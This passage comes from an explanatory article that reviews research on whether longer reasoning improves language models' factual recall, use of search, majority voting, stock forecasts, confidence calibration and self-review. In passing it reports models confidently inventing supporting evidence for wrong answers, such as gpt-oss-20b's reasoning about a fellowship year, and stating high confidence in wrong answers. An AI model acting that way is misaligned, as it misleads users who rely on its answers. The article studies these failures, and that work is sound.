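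The reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and 5–20% of the facts that they had apparently not stored. If the facts in the second group had been both arbitrary and missing, then by the theorem the models could have recovered them only by lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the models may have inferred some of these facts from related ones, and may have stored others that the storage test failed to detect.

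The 95–98% figure probably doesn't apply to the questions in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, because facts from Wikipedia are relatively prominent. The passages the models had to complete may also have contained hints, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed. Still, the results show that a wrong answer about an obscure fact is weak evidence that the model never learned it. Flat accuracy over a wide range of thinking times is better evidence, but a model may have stored a fact in a way that no amount of thinking retrieves.

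*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning helps with questions that involve no steps. The first is the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% with no reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation that does not depend on their content. On a measure that gives most weight to whether the right answer appears somewhere in many samples, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

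Related facts also help. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that list, except the one that revealed the answer, and it still answered correctly.

This kind of recall can mislead when the related facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash web search and had it check the facts in each of its own reasoning chains. Chains with only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when chains for the same question were compared. Keeping only the chains whose facts had passed the check raised accuracy from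 27.9% to 31.3%. That gain is consistent with the theorem because the checker's web search brought in outside information.

### The same questions with and without search

Zhao and colleagues also compared an information-limited setting with one in which the model could look things up. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test for AI agents that search through documents. In one question, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s whose allegorical theme is the subject of a 2023 article. The only clue to the article's author is that someone of the same name once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal.

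*CORE* (2026), a later paper on search agents, reports that the full test has 830 questions and a collection of 100,195 web documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) explains that people verified the documents that support each answer, and that the collection also includes misleading documents that are hard to tell from useful ones. Because the collection is fixed, differences between runs can't come from changes on the live web.

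GPT-5 mini answered the questions with and without a search tool, using increasing amounts of reasoning. With search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned more, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 71% right at first and 87% with more reasoning. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

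The theorem predicts this. A search tool adds information from outside the model, so the limit becomes whatever the model and the documents contain together. More thinking can then help the model find and use more of that evidence.

The experiment covers one model and a small sample, however, and it doesn't isolate the effect of computation. A model that thinks longer with a search tool can also run more searches and read more documents, so some of its improvement may come from the extra information. A cleaner test would give the model the verified documents at the start and vary only the thinking time. The quality of the search tool also matters. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 70.1% with a stronger document finder, and it needed fewer searches.

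### Drawing many answers

Drawing many answers to the same question looks like a way around the limit, because one of them might be right. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100, but with $p = 0$ it stays at zero for any number of tries.

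Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday and guesses a random date each time has a probability $p$ of 1/365 of being right on each guess. After 100 guesses, the chance that at least one was right is 24%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because picking out the right date takes a verifier, here someone who already knows the birthday. Without a verifier, 100 random dates are no more useful to a user than one. For the same reason, a high score for "at least one right answer in 100" can overstate a model's knowledge, especially if there are few plausible answers.

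Majority voting needs no verifier, but it selects the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, and various rare answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time. With 100 samples, the right answer almost certainly appears, typically about 30 times, but it wins the vote only about 11% of the time. With 1,000 samples it almost never wins, so more computation makes the result of the vote more consistent but less accurate.

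Voting therefore improves accuracy only on questions where the right answer is already the most common one but the model doesn't always give it. Such questions seem to have been rare in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points from 15 chains. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each gained about 1 point from the first five chains and nothing from the next ten.

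The same arithmetic helps explain why voting reduced wrong answers. When a model has no information, its guesses may be scattered, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. If it says "I don't know" 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many dates, each below 10%, "I don't know" wins the vote even though most chains contain a guess. But if the guesses cluster on one plausible date, voting can turn an occasional error into a consistent one.

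### Picking stocks

A forecast can depend on information that does not exist yet. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more reasoning helps with one such task, ranking stocks by how well they will do over the next five trading sessions. They used three recent models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 241 trading days in 2024, each model scored the same 100 US stocks, and a simulated portfolio bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten.

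Chen and Wang gave the models price and trading data, news articles, or the same articles with company names and dates masked to prevent the models from using stored information about how a company's shares had done in 2024. For each model, they changed only the reasoning level, comparing low reasoning with none. Gemini can't turn reasoning off completely, so they used its minimal setting instead of none.

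None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable improvement in returns after trading costs. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and chance could explain all of them. The largest was a gain of 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per day for DeepSeek on price data, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +19.6. The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points would be worthwhile, but the study could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 19 basis points, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

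The study barely tests long reasoning in GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper's token counts imply that at low effort the model used only about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per batch across its three reasoning levels.

The only clear sign of harm also comes from DeepSeek. Chen and Wang ran it three times on 48 of the dates with masked news, and low reasoning earned 9.0 basis points per day less than no reasoning (95% interval 1.8 to 16.2). High and maximum reasoning also earned less than no reasoning on these dates with all three kinds of input, though most of those differences could be chance. Over the full year, however, low reasoning with masked news earned 1.4 basis points more than no reasoning, a difference well within chance. The loss may therefore be due as much to the 48 dates as to the reasoning.

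Stock picking may well be limited by missing information. Past prices and the morning's news probably contain little about which of 100 heavily traded stocks will do best over the next week, and 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison lost money on average. But the study can't establish that this is why reasoning didn't help. Chen and Wang point out that a longer chain might also give too much weight to a weak news story, or lead the model to abandon a good first judgment. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that randomly varies the content of the reasoning, or a task where the intermediate steps can be checked.

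## Stated confidence in wrong answers as reasoning effort rises

A model that answers a question it should have declined can still reduce the harm by stating low confidence, but models don't always do this. In one example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned the sculptor Richard Serra to make a "splash piece". The model reasoned from Serra's birth year and early career and answered 1961, with a stated confidence of 75%. The correct year is 1969.

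If a model's stated confidence in a wrong answer fell from 75% to 30% as it thought longer, the extra thinking would be useful even if the answer stayed the same. A rise to 90% would make the answer more misleading. Experiments have found both increases and decreases in confidence, partly because they compare different things.

### Two models at three effort levels

Mei and colleagues at Princeton used ARC-Challenge, MMLU, SimpleQA, StrategyQA (questions that need unstated intermediate steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They compared effort levels in only two of their four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, because DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave too little control over thinking time. For o3-mini, they used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings, estimated how many thinking tokens each corresponded to, and gave Claude similar budgets. Most of the results are averages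 over the two models.

Averaged over all the datasets, higher effort made the models more accurate and better calibrated, though the paper's abstract reports only that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

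If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. A change in average confidence is then the sum of the other two changes:

$$\Delta\,\text{confidence} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy} + \Delta\,\text{ECE}$$

If the GPQA figures are percentage points, average confidence rose by about 10.8 − 5.5 = 5.3 points. This is approximate, since the models may have been underconfident in some groups, but it suggests that they became more confident on both datasets. On GPQA, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so calibration improved, while on SimpleQA accuracy did not rise as much as confidence.

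Over all five datasets, most answers came with 85–100% confidence at every effort level, and the share in that range grew with effort. In some narrower confidence ranges, such as 90–95%, accuracy fell as the number of answers increased.

### Questions wrong at every effort level

Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels (low, medium and high). On these questions, expected calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

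The name of the measure makes this result sound more complicated than it is. Accuracy is zero in every confidence group, so the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| = \text{average stated confidence}$$

On questions that o3-mini never got right, its average stated confidence was 7 points higher at high effort. The questions were the same at each effort level, so the increase can't come from a change in their difficulty.

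A model's stated confidence in its wrong answers can rise without its confidence becoming less reliable overall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort and gets 50 right, stating 50% confidence each time. At high effort, it gets the same 50 questions right, plus 20 more, and states 70% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated at both levels, yet its confidence on the 30 questions it got wrong both times rose from 50% to 70%. A model that can't tell which of its answers are still wrong will become more confident in those too when its accuracy improves.

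This could explain part of the increase, especially on datasets like GPQA, where accuracy rose a lot. It explains little on SimpleQA, where the models gained few right answers to justify their higher confidence. In either case, a reader who gets an answer that is still wrong is more likely to be misled.

Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. They compare this to a 2006 study by Shynkaruk and Thompson, in which people who had more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same. The made-up evidence in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about John Mylopoulos fits this explanation, but the effort comparison measured only the final numbers, not what caused them. The size of the effect also seems to depend heavily on the model, given the difference between o3-mini and Claude.

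### Predicting how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied thinking time over a much wider range, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. It measured a different kind of confidence, although it often appears to be about the same problem.

The researchers took statements from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Many findings in these reports are labeled "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers removed the label and had the model predict it. They also had it predict how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified various substances and exposures, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

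A model that predicts "high" when the experts chose "medium" overstates the strength of the science. This error doesn't show how sure the model is of its prediction. A model could, for example, be 95% sure that the correct label is "low confidence".

On 300 climate statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 41.7% of the labels correctly without thinking. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain is only 10 statements and could easily be chance. The later drop is 28 statements, but comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates it. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was turned on, and was 62.2% with the largest budget.

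Thinking also made the predicted labels too high on average. The researchers' measure of overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens on the climate statements, and from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on the cancer classifications. These figures cover only the first 2% of the range of budgets, so they support the claim that a little thinking made the model overstate scientific certainty, but not that the problem kept growing up to 24,576 tokens.

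Some of the labels can also be guessed from the wording of the statements. When Lacombe and colleagues gave all 300 statements to OpenAI's o3 at once, it wrote a short program that looked for words such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program labelled 40.7% of the statements correctly, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did without thinking. Three people without climate expertise got 36.2% right.

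Giving the models web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models lacked access to evidence more than they lacked reasoning ability.

But the IPCC reports are online, with the confidence label in brackets at the end of each statement, so a model could find the label by searching for the statement. The researchers report no test that blocked these reports or checked which pages the models had opened. A small model they trained on thousands of other labeled statements reached only 53.7%, so looking up the labels is a more likely explanation for the 89% score than judging the underlying studies independently.

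Either way, search gave the models information they lacked. But if they mostly found the labels, the result is weak evidence of how well they would judge a new scientific claim that no expert panel has rated.

### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, concluded nearly the opposite of Mei and colleagues. They compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built from the same or closely related base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two factual and four that needed more reasoning, and then chose one of ten descriptions of their confidence, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

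The researchers used three measures. One was ECE. Another was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

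The paper reports that the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy was only part of the reason. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had similar accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042. More than 80% of the non-reasoning model's answers had a confidence of about 85% or 95%, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

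The count of 33 should be 32, because the full results include another comparison in which the reasoning model did slightly worse on one measure. On one set of mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105 and its counterpart had 0.094. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, also have identical results to three decimal places on all six datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out one of them gives 26 of 30, still a clear majority.

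How the models expressed confidence matters more. In a side experiment, the models gave a probability directly instead of choosing a description. ECE became worse for most of them, and on NonambigQA, the harder factual dataset, the reasoning models largely lost their advantage in ECE. GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306 there, compared with 0.217 for its non-reasoning counterpart, and two other pairs were nearly tied. The reasoning models still had better Brier scores in three of the four pairs and better AUROC in all four. Mei and colleagues asked for numbers from 0 to 100, so the format may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

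Yoon and colleagues also tested how confidence changes during a single chain of reasoning. They cut it off at every tenth of its length and had the model give an answer and a confidence level. On the two factual datasets, accuracy stayed fairly stable, but the reasoning models' calibration steadily improved on almost every measure. The non-reasoning models' calibration did not improve in this way.

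To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers used another model to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains. When the chains kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer, with no alternatives or backtracking, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109.

These results suggest why longer reasoning may improve calibration here but produce increasingly confident wrong answers elsewhere. A chain that seriously considers other answers gives the model reasons for doubt. If the model instead settles on an answer early and then collects support for it, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2005, its chain is closer to the edited ones, which contained only support. The effect of more tokens would then depend on how the model uses them. This fits the finding that adding "Wait" to the end of the chains did not consistently improve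 calibration further.

### Tasks where the model has what it needs

*Is That Your Final Answer? Test-Time Scaling Improves Selective Question Answering* (2025) also reports a favorable finding, that more thinking helps a model decide when to answer problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It recommends scoring models under both "Exam Odds", where wrong answers carry no penalty, and "Jeopardy Odds", where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains.

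Under the second rule, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1$$

The model should therefore answer only if $p$ is above 50%. Better confidence estimates raise the score even if the model can't solve more problems.

This result is hard to apply to obscure facts. The experiment used AIME because longer thinking gives the most consistent improvements there. AIME problems are mostly compute-limited, so a long calculation that works out is a good reason for more confidence. The experiment also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens, which can differ from the confidence a model states.

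Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to find every solution to problems that have several. One task was to build every course timetable without conflicts, and another was to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 6, the solutions are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. A model that finds only two of these and states 95% confidence that its list is complete is overconfident, even though both solutions are correct.

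These questions also contain all the information needed to answer them. The researchers compared a short-reasoning and a long-reasoning model from each of three families, measuring the gap between stated confidence and the share of solutions found. The gap was above 78 percentage points for all three short-reasoning models and at least 18 points smaller for their long-reasoning counterparts. It was below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini.

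However, the open models remained very overconfident. On the timetables, Qwen3-8B with thinking found 10% of the solutions, and its calibration error of 77% implies an average confidence of about 87% that it had found them all.

Guan and colleagues also interrupted reasoning at several points. As the model reasoned longer, it found more solutions and became less confident, the opposite of what happened on SimpleQA. Finding another timetable shows that the earlier list was incomplete, but coming up with a fourth possible year for an award gives the model no comparable way to check its earlier guess.

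### The same models on reasoning and on facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested the same models on both kinds of question. For two sizes of Qwen model, they compared three versions: an ordinary one, one trained on another model's reasoning chains, and one that had gone through further reinforcement learning (training by reward, as with DeepSeek-R1). They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

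The table gives ECE on graduate-level science (GPQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA), and the number of questions the models declined on SimpleQA and another factual test, FreshQA. The arrows run from the ordinary model to the reasoning models, with the model trained by reinforcement learning last.

| Models | ECE, GPQA | ECE, SimpleQA | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 0.469 → 0.244 → 0.225 | 0.625 → 0.719 → 0.705 | 1,136 → 102 → 103 |
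| Qwen, 32B | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 2,492 → 76 → 63 |
| DeepSeek | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.515 → 0.324 | 480 → 81 |

All the reasoning models were better calibrated on science. On SimpleQA, only DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated, while the smaller models were worse or about the same. But every reasoning model declined to answer far fewer factual questions.

The calibration figures cover only attempted questions, and the ordinary models had declined many hard ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared calibration on only the factual questions that all versions of a model had answered. The 14B reasoning models were still clearly worse calibrated than the ordinary one, with ECEs of 0.692 and 0.684 compared with 0.598. At 32B, reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference, with an ECE of 0.600 compared with 0.591 for the ordinary model.

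The questions that only the reasoning models answered are the most relevant here. The 32B model trained on reasoning chains got 3.7% of them right, with an ECE of 0.717. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 75% (3.7 + 71.7). DeepSeek-R1 did better, with 11.4% right and an average confidence of about 49% by the same calculation.

Reasoning training does not always reduce abstention. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier results from the SimpleQA team, who found that OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and declined more questions. The other models' willingness to answer may therefore depend on how their developers trained them.

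### How far the findings conflict

Two papers compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on factual questions and reached opposite results. Yoon and colleagues found the reasoning model much better calibrated on TriviaQA, where the models got about 72% of the questions right. Zeng and colleagues found it worse calibrated on SimpleQA, where the models got only 5–7% right. Reasoning may help a model judge how well it remembers a fact when it has learned it, but lead it to make up arguments for an answer when it hasn't. The prompts also differed, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

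Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one also doesn't show what happens when a user raises the effort setting from low to high, because low effort already includes some thinking. Calibration could improve with the first few hundred tokens and worsen later, much as Gemini 2.5's recall of obscure facts improved early and then leveled off.

Another apparent conflict comes from comparing different questions. In their science tests, Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower confidence, which seems to contradict the effort experiment. But models tend to write longer chains for harder questions. Suppose a model behaves as follows:

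| Question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 tokens, 90% confident | 1,000 tokens, 92% confident |
| Hard | 2,000 tokens, 60% confident | 8,000 tokens, 70% confident |

At either effort level, the model is less confident on the question with the longer reasoning chain. But more effort makes it more confident on both questions, which can be seen only by comparing its confidence on the same question across effort levels.

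These distinctions don't resolve all the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues cut off reasoning chains at different points, keeping the question and model fixed, and found that calibration on factual questions improved with more thinking. Mei and colleagues found that it worsened on SimpleQA. They used different models and questions that those models mostly couldn't answer, so both results could be right. The evidence for increasing overconfidence is strongest where accuracy is low and extra thinking does little to raise it. It doesn't support a general rule that longer reasoning makes confidence less reliable.

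These experiments used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they don't settle whether late-2026 models still become more confident in wrong answers at higher effort. The recent AA-Omniscience results show how often models answer when they should decline, but not how confident they are in those answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, also collects stated confidence, but its calibration scores need careful reading because an overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Isolating the effect of effort would require testing the same model at several effort settings.

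Overconfident answers can also affect how people judge their own knowledge. In an experiment by Capraro and colleagues, wrong AI advice made people less accurate and less willing to say "I don't know".

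## Asking a model to review its own answer

A user who doubts a confident answer can ask the model to check it. In self-review, the model examines its own answer or reasoning without any tool, document or person to verify it. The review takes more computation, so it is another way to add thinking time.

Self-review can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model may likewise detect an invalid step in a proof it couldn't have written, though confirming that a long proof is correct usually takes an expert or a proof checker.

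Arbitrary facts have no such shortcut. If gpt-oss-20b reviews its answer that John Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 2005, it can check the date only against the same memory that produced it. The review might lead the model to withdraw the date or state less confidence in it. But the information bound still applies, so if the model never learned the year, it can get the year right only by luck.

### When a review raises accuracy

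A review can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $x$ the share of right answers that the review spoils, and $y$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a - ax + (1-a)\,y$$

so the review helps only if $(1-a)\,y > ax$.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers, changing 10% of the right ones to wrong and correcting 10% of the wrong ones. It loses 6 right answers and gains 4, so accuracy falls to 58%. Accuracy falls even though the two rates are equal because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones.

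The condition can also be written as a limit on the starting accuracy:

$$a < \frac{y}{x+y}$$

If a model corrects wrong answers at the same rate as it spoils right ones, a review improves its accuracy only if it starts below 50%. To improve from 90%, a model must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Repeating the review doesn't remove this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyzes repeated review of a single question when the model sees only its latest answer in each round. If the model changes right answers to wrong ones at a constant rate $x$ and wrong answers to right ones at a constant rate $y$, the chance of a right answer moves toward $y/(x+y)$. In the example, if every question had the same rates, accuracy would fall from 60% to 58%, 56.4% and 55.1% over three rounds, and approach 50%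 with more. Real rates differ between questions, so a model's average accuracy may not follow this path exactly.

### The negative results of 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most cited tests of self-review. The researchers had models answer a question, criticize the answer, and then answer again using the criticism. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the researchers suggest that asking for a review led the model to switch to one of them.

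Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, so $x$ was zero and every corrected answer raised the score. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%. Some of that rise may be guesswork, because a prompt to try again reveals that the last choice was wrong.

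In the same study, several copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's solutions to the mathematics problems and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

None of these were reasoning models. The GPT-4 scores also come from only 200 questions per test, so the smaller drops could be chance.

### Answers that are easy or hard to check

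Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks that differ in how easy an answer is to check. The easiest answers to check were for SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. The hardest to check were answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which need expert knowledge.

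The table converts their results into the share of right answers that the review made wrong ($x$), the share of wrong answers it corrected ($y$), and accuracy before and after the review. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT: spoiled / repaired | SAT: accuracy | HLE: spoiled / repaired | HLE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% / 50% | 35% → 65% | 63% / 10% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
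| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 74% | 76% → 94% | 77% / 12% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% / 68% | 79% → 93% | 63% / 17% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% / 58% | 61% → 83% | 52% / 19% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% / 100% | 97% → 100% | 27% / 16% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On HLE, they changed between a quarter and three quarters of their right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because they had few right answers to begin with. At the rates at which Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected and spoiled answers, review would lower accuracy for a model that started above 37%. Gemini started at 34%. A model with the same rates that started at 60% would fall to about 50%.

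The HLE gains are weak evidence that the models found knowledge they had missed at first. On a multiple-choice test, a model that switches away from a wrong option will sometimes pick the right one by chance. Only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, shows that self-review can lower accuracy when a model starts with more right answers. Across five models with thinking turned off, self-review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized a correct solution. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. The break-even condition predicts this larger drop on easy questions if the model's rates are similar on both. According to the paper,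 checking a solution in this field often takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it.

Some reported gains may not involve any change of answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that a grading program marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer, for example because the model ran out of tokens. If the second response ends with a readable answer, the score rises as though the model had corrected a mistake. Once they separated these cases from those in which both answers were readable, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and thinking turned off showed almost no real change on most tasks. In a smaller test of two much larger models, reviews appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 percentage points, but none of the rise came from cases with two readable answers. The same problem could inflate gains in other studies of self-review.

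### Models trained to backtrack

Reasoning models already review their work before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to write "wait" and start again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps on mathematics problems. They found the first complete answer in the reasoning chains of eight models, including gpt-oss-20b and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and tracked whether it changed afterwards.

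More than 90% of the later re-examinations confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures probably understate how useful backtracking is. Many of the first answers were already right, and the count leaves out mistakes that a model caught before its first complete answer. The gains are small but positive for all eight models, so on mathematics their internal reviews passed the break-even test that GPT-4's separate reviews had failed.

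Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on reasoning chains that contained either one answer or six successive answers. The models trained on the longer chains scored about 4 points higher, but nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers. Practice with backtracking seems to have made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at correcting their wrong answers.

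In mathematics, a model can also notice a mistake when a wrong step contradicts a later one. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, near the start of models' solutions and found that models can recover from them as they continue. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), mainly a study of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, found that isolated corrections early in a chain of reasoning were often compatible with success, but clusters of backtracking later on were associated with wrong answers. Harder problems may well cause both the clusters and the errors.

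A model that has already checked its work while reasoning may have few errors left for a separate review to catch. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini Pro gained less from review than most of the weaker models, and they suggest that it may already have corrected itself while reasoning. It also had fewer errors to fix on most tasks. These studies didn't include the flagship models of late 2026, and the two rates haven't been measured for those models.

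### Reviewing only the confidence

A model can review an answer without changing it. Mei and colleagues had a model answer a question and state its confidence, then gave the question, reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model. The second copy only stated its own confidence that the answer was right, so accuracy stayed the same and any change in calibration came from the new confidence ratings.

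They used three prompts. In the neutral one, they asked the second copy to think about the reasoning and state a confidence. In a more severe one, they told it to identify the flaws in the reasoning. In the most severe one, they gave the same instruction but left out the first copy's confidence, so that the second copy couldn't simply adopt it.

The researchers tested this on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA with three models. They left out Gemini because it gave too little support for analyzing its reasoning. On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse. It increased the number of answers with 85–100% confidence and raised the calibration error on SimpleQA. Telling the second copy to look for flaws reduced calibration error on all three datasets. The most severe prompt also reduced calibration error on SimpleQA and GPQA, but not on StrategyQA, where the models were right more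 often.

Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA with the two severe prompts, but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. Claude had been the best calibrated of the three beforehand, and the researchers don't know why its calibration got worse when the others' improved.

It is unclear whether the second copies of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 distinguished wrong answers from right ones. A prompt that demands flaws could lower confidence in every answer. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions right and always states 90% confidence. If the review lowers its confidence to 60% on every answer, the calibration error falls from 0.70 to 0.40, but a user still can't use the confidence figures to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a test where the model is right 80% of the time, the same change would raise the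 error from 0.10 to 0.20. The worse result on StrategyQA fits this explanation. AUROC would help settle the question, but the experiment measured only calibration error.

### Checking against documents

The same model can review its answer much better when it has something to compare it with. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a review method for questions that a model answers by searching. The team includes all three researchers behind the obscure-fact experiments.

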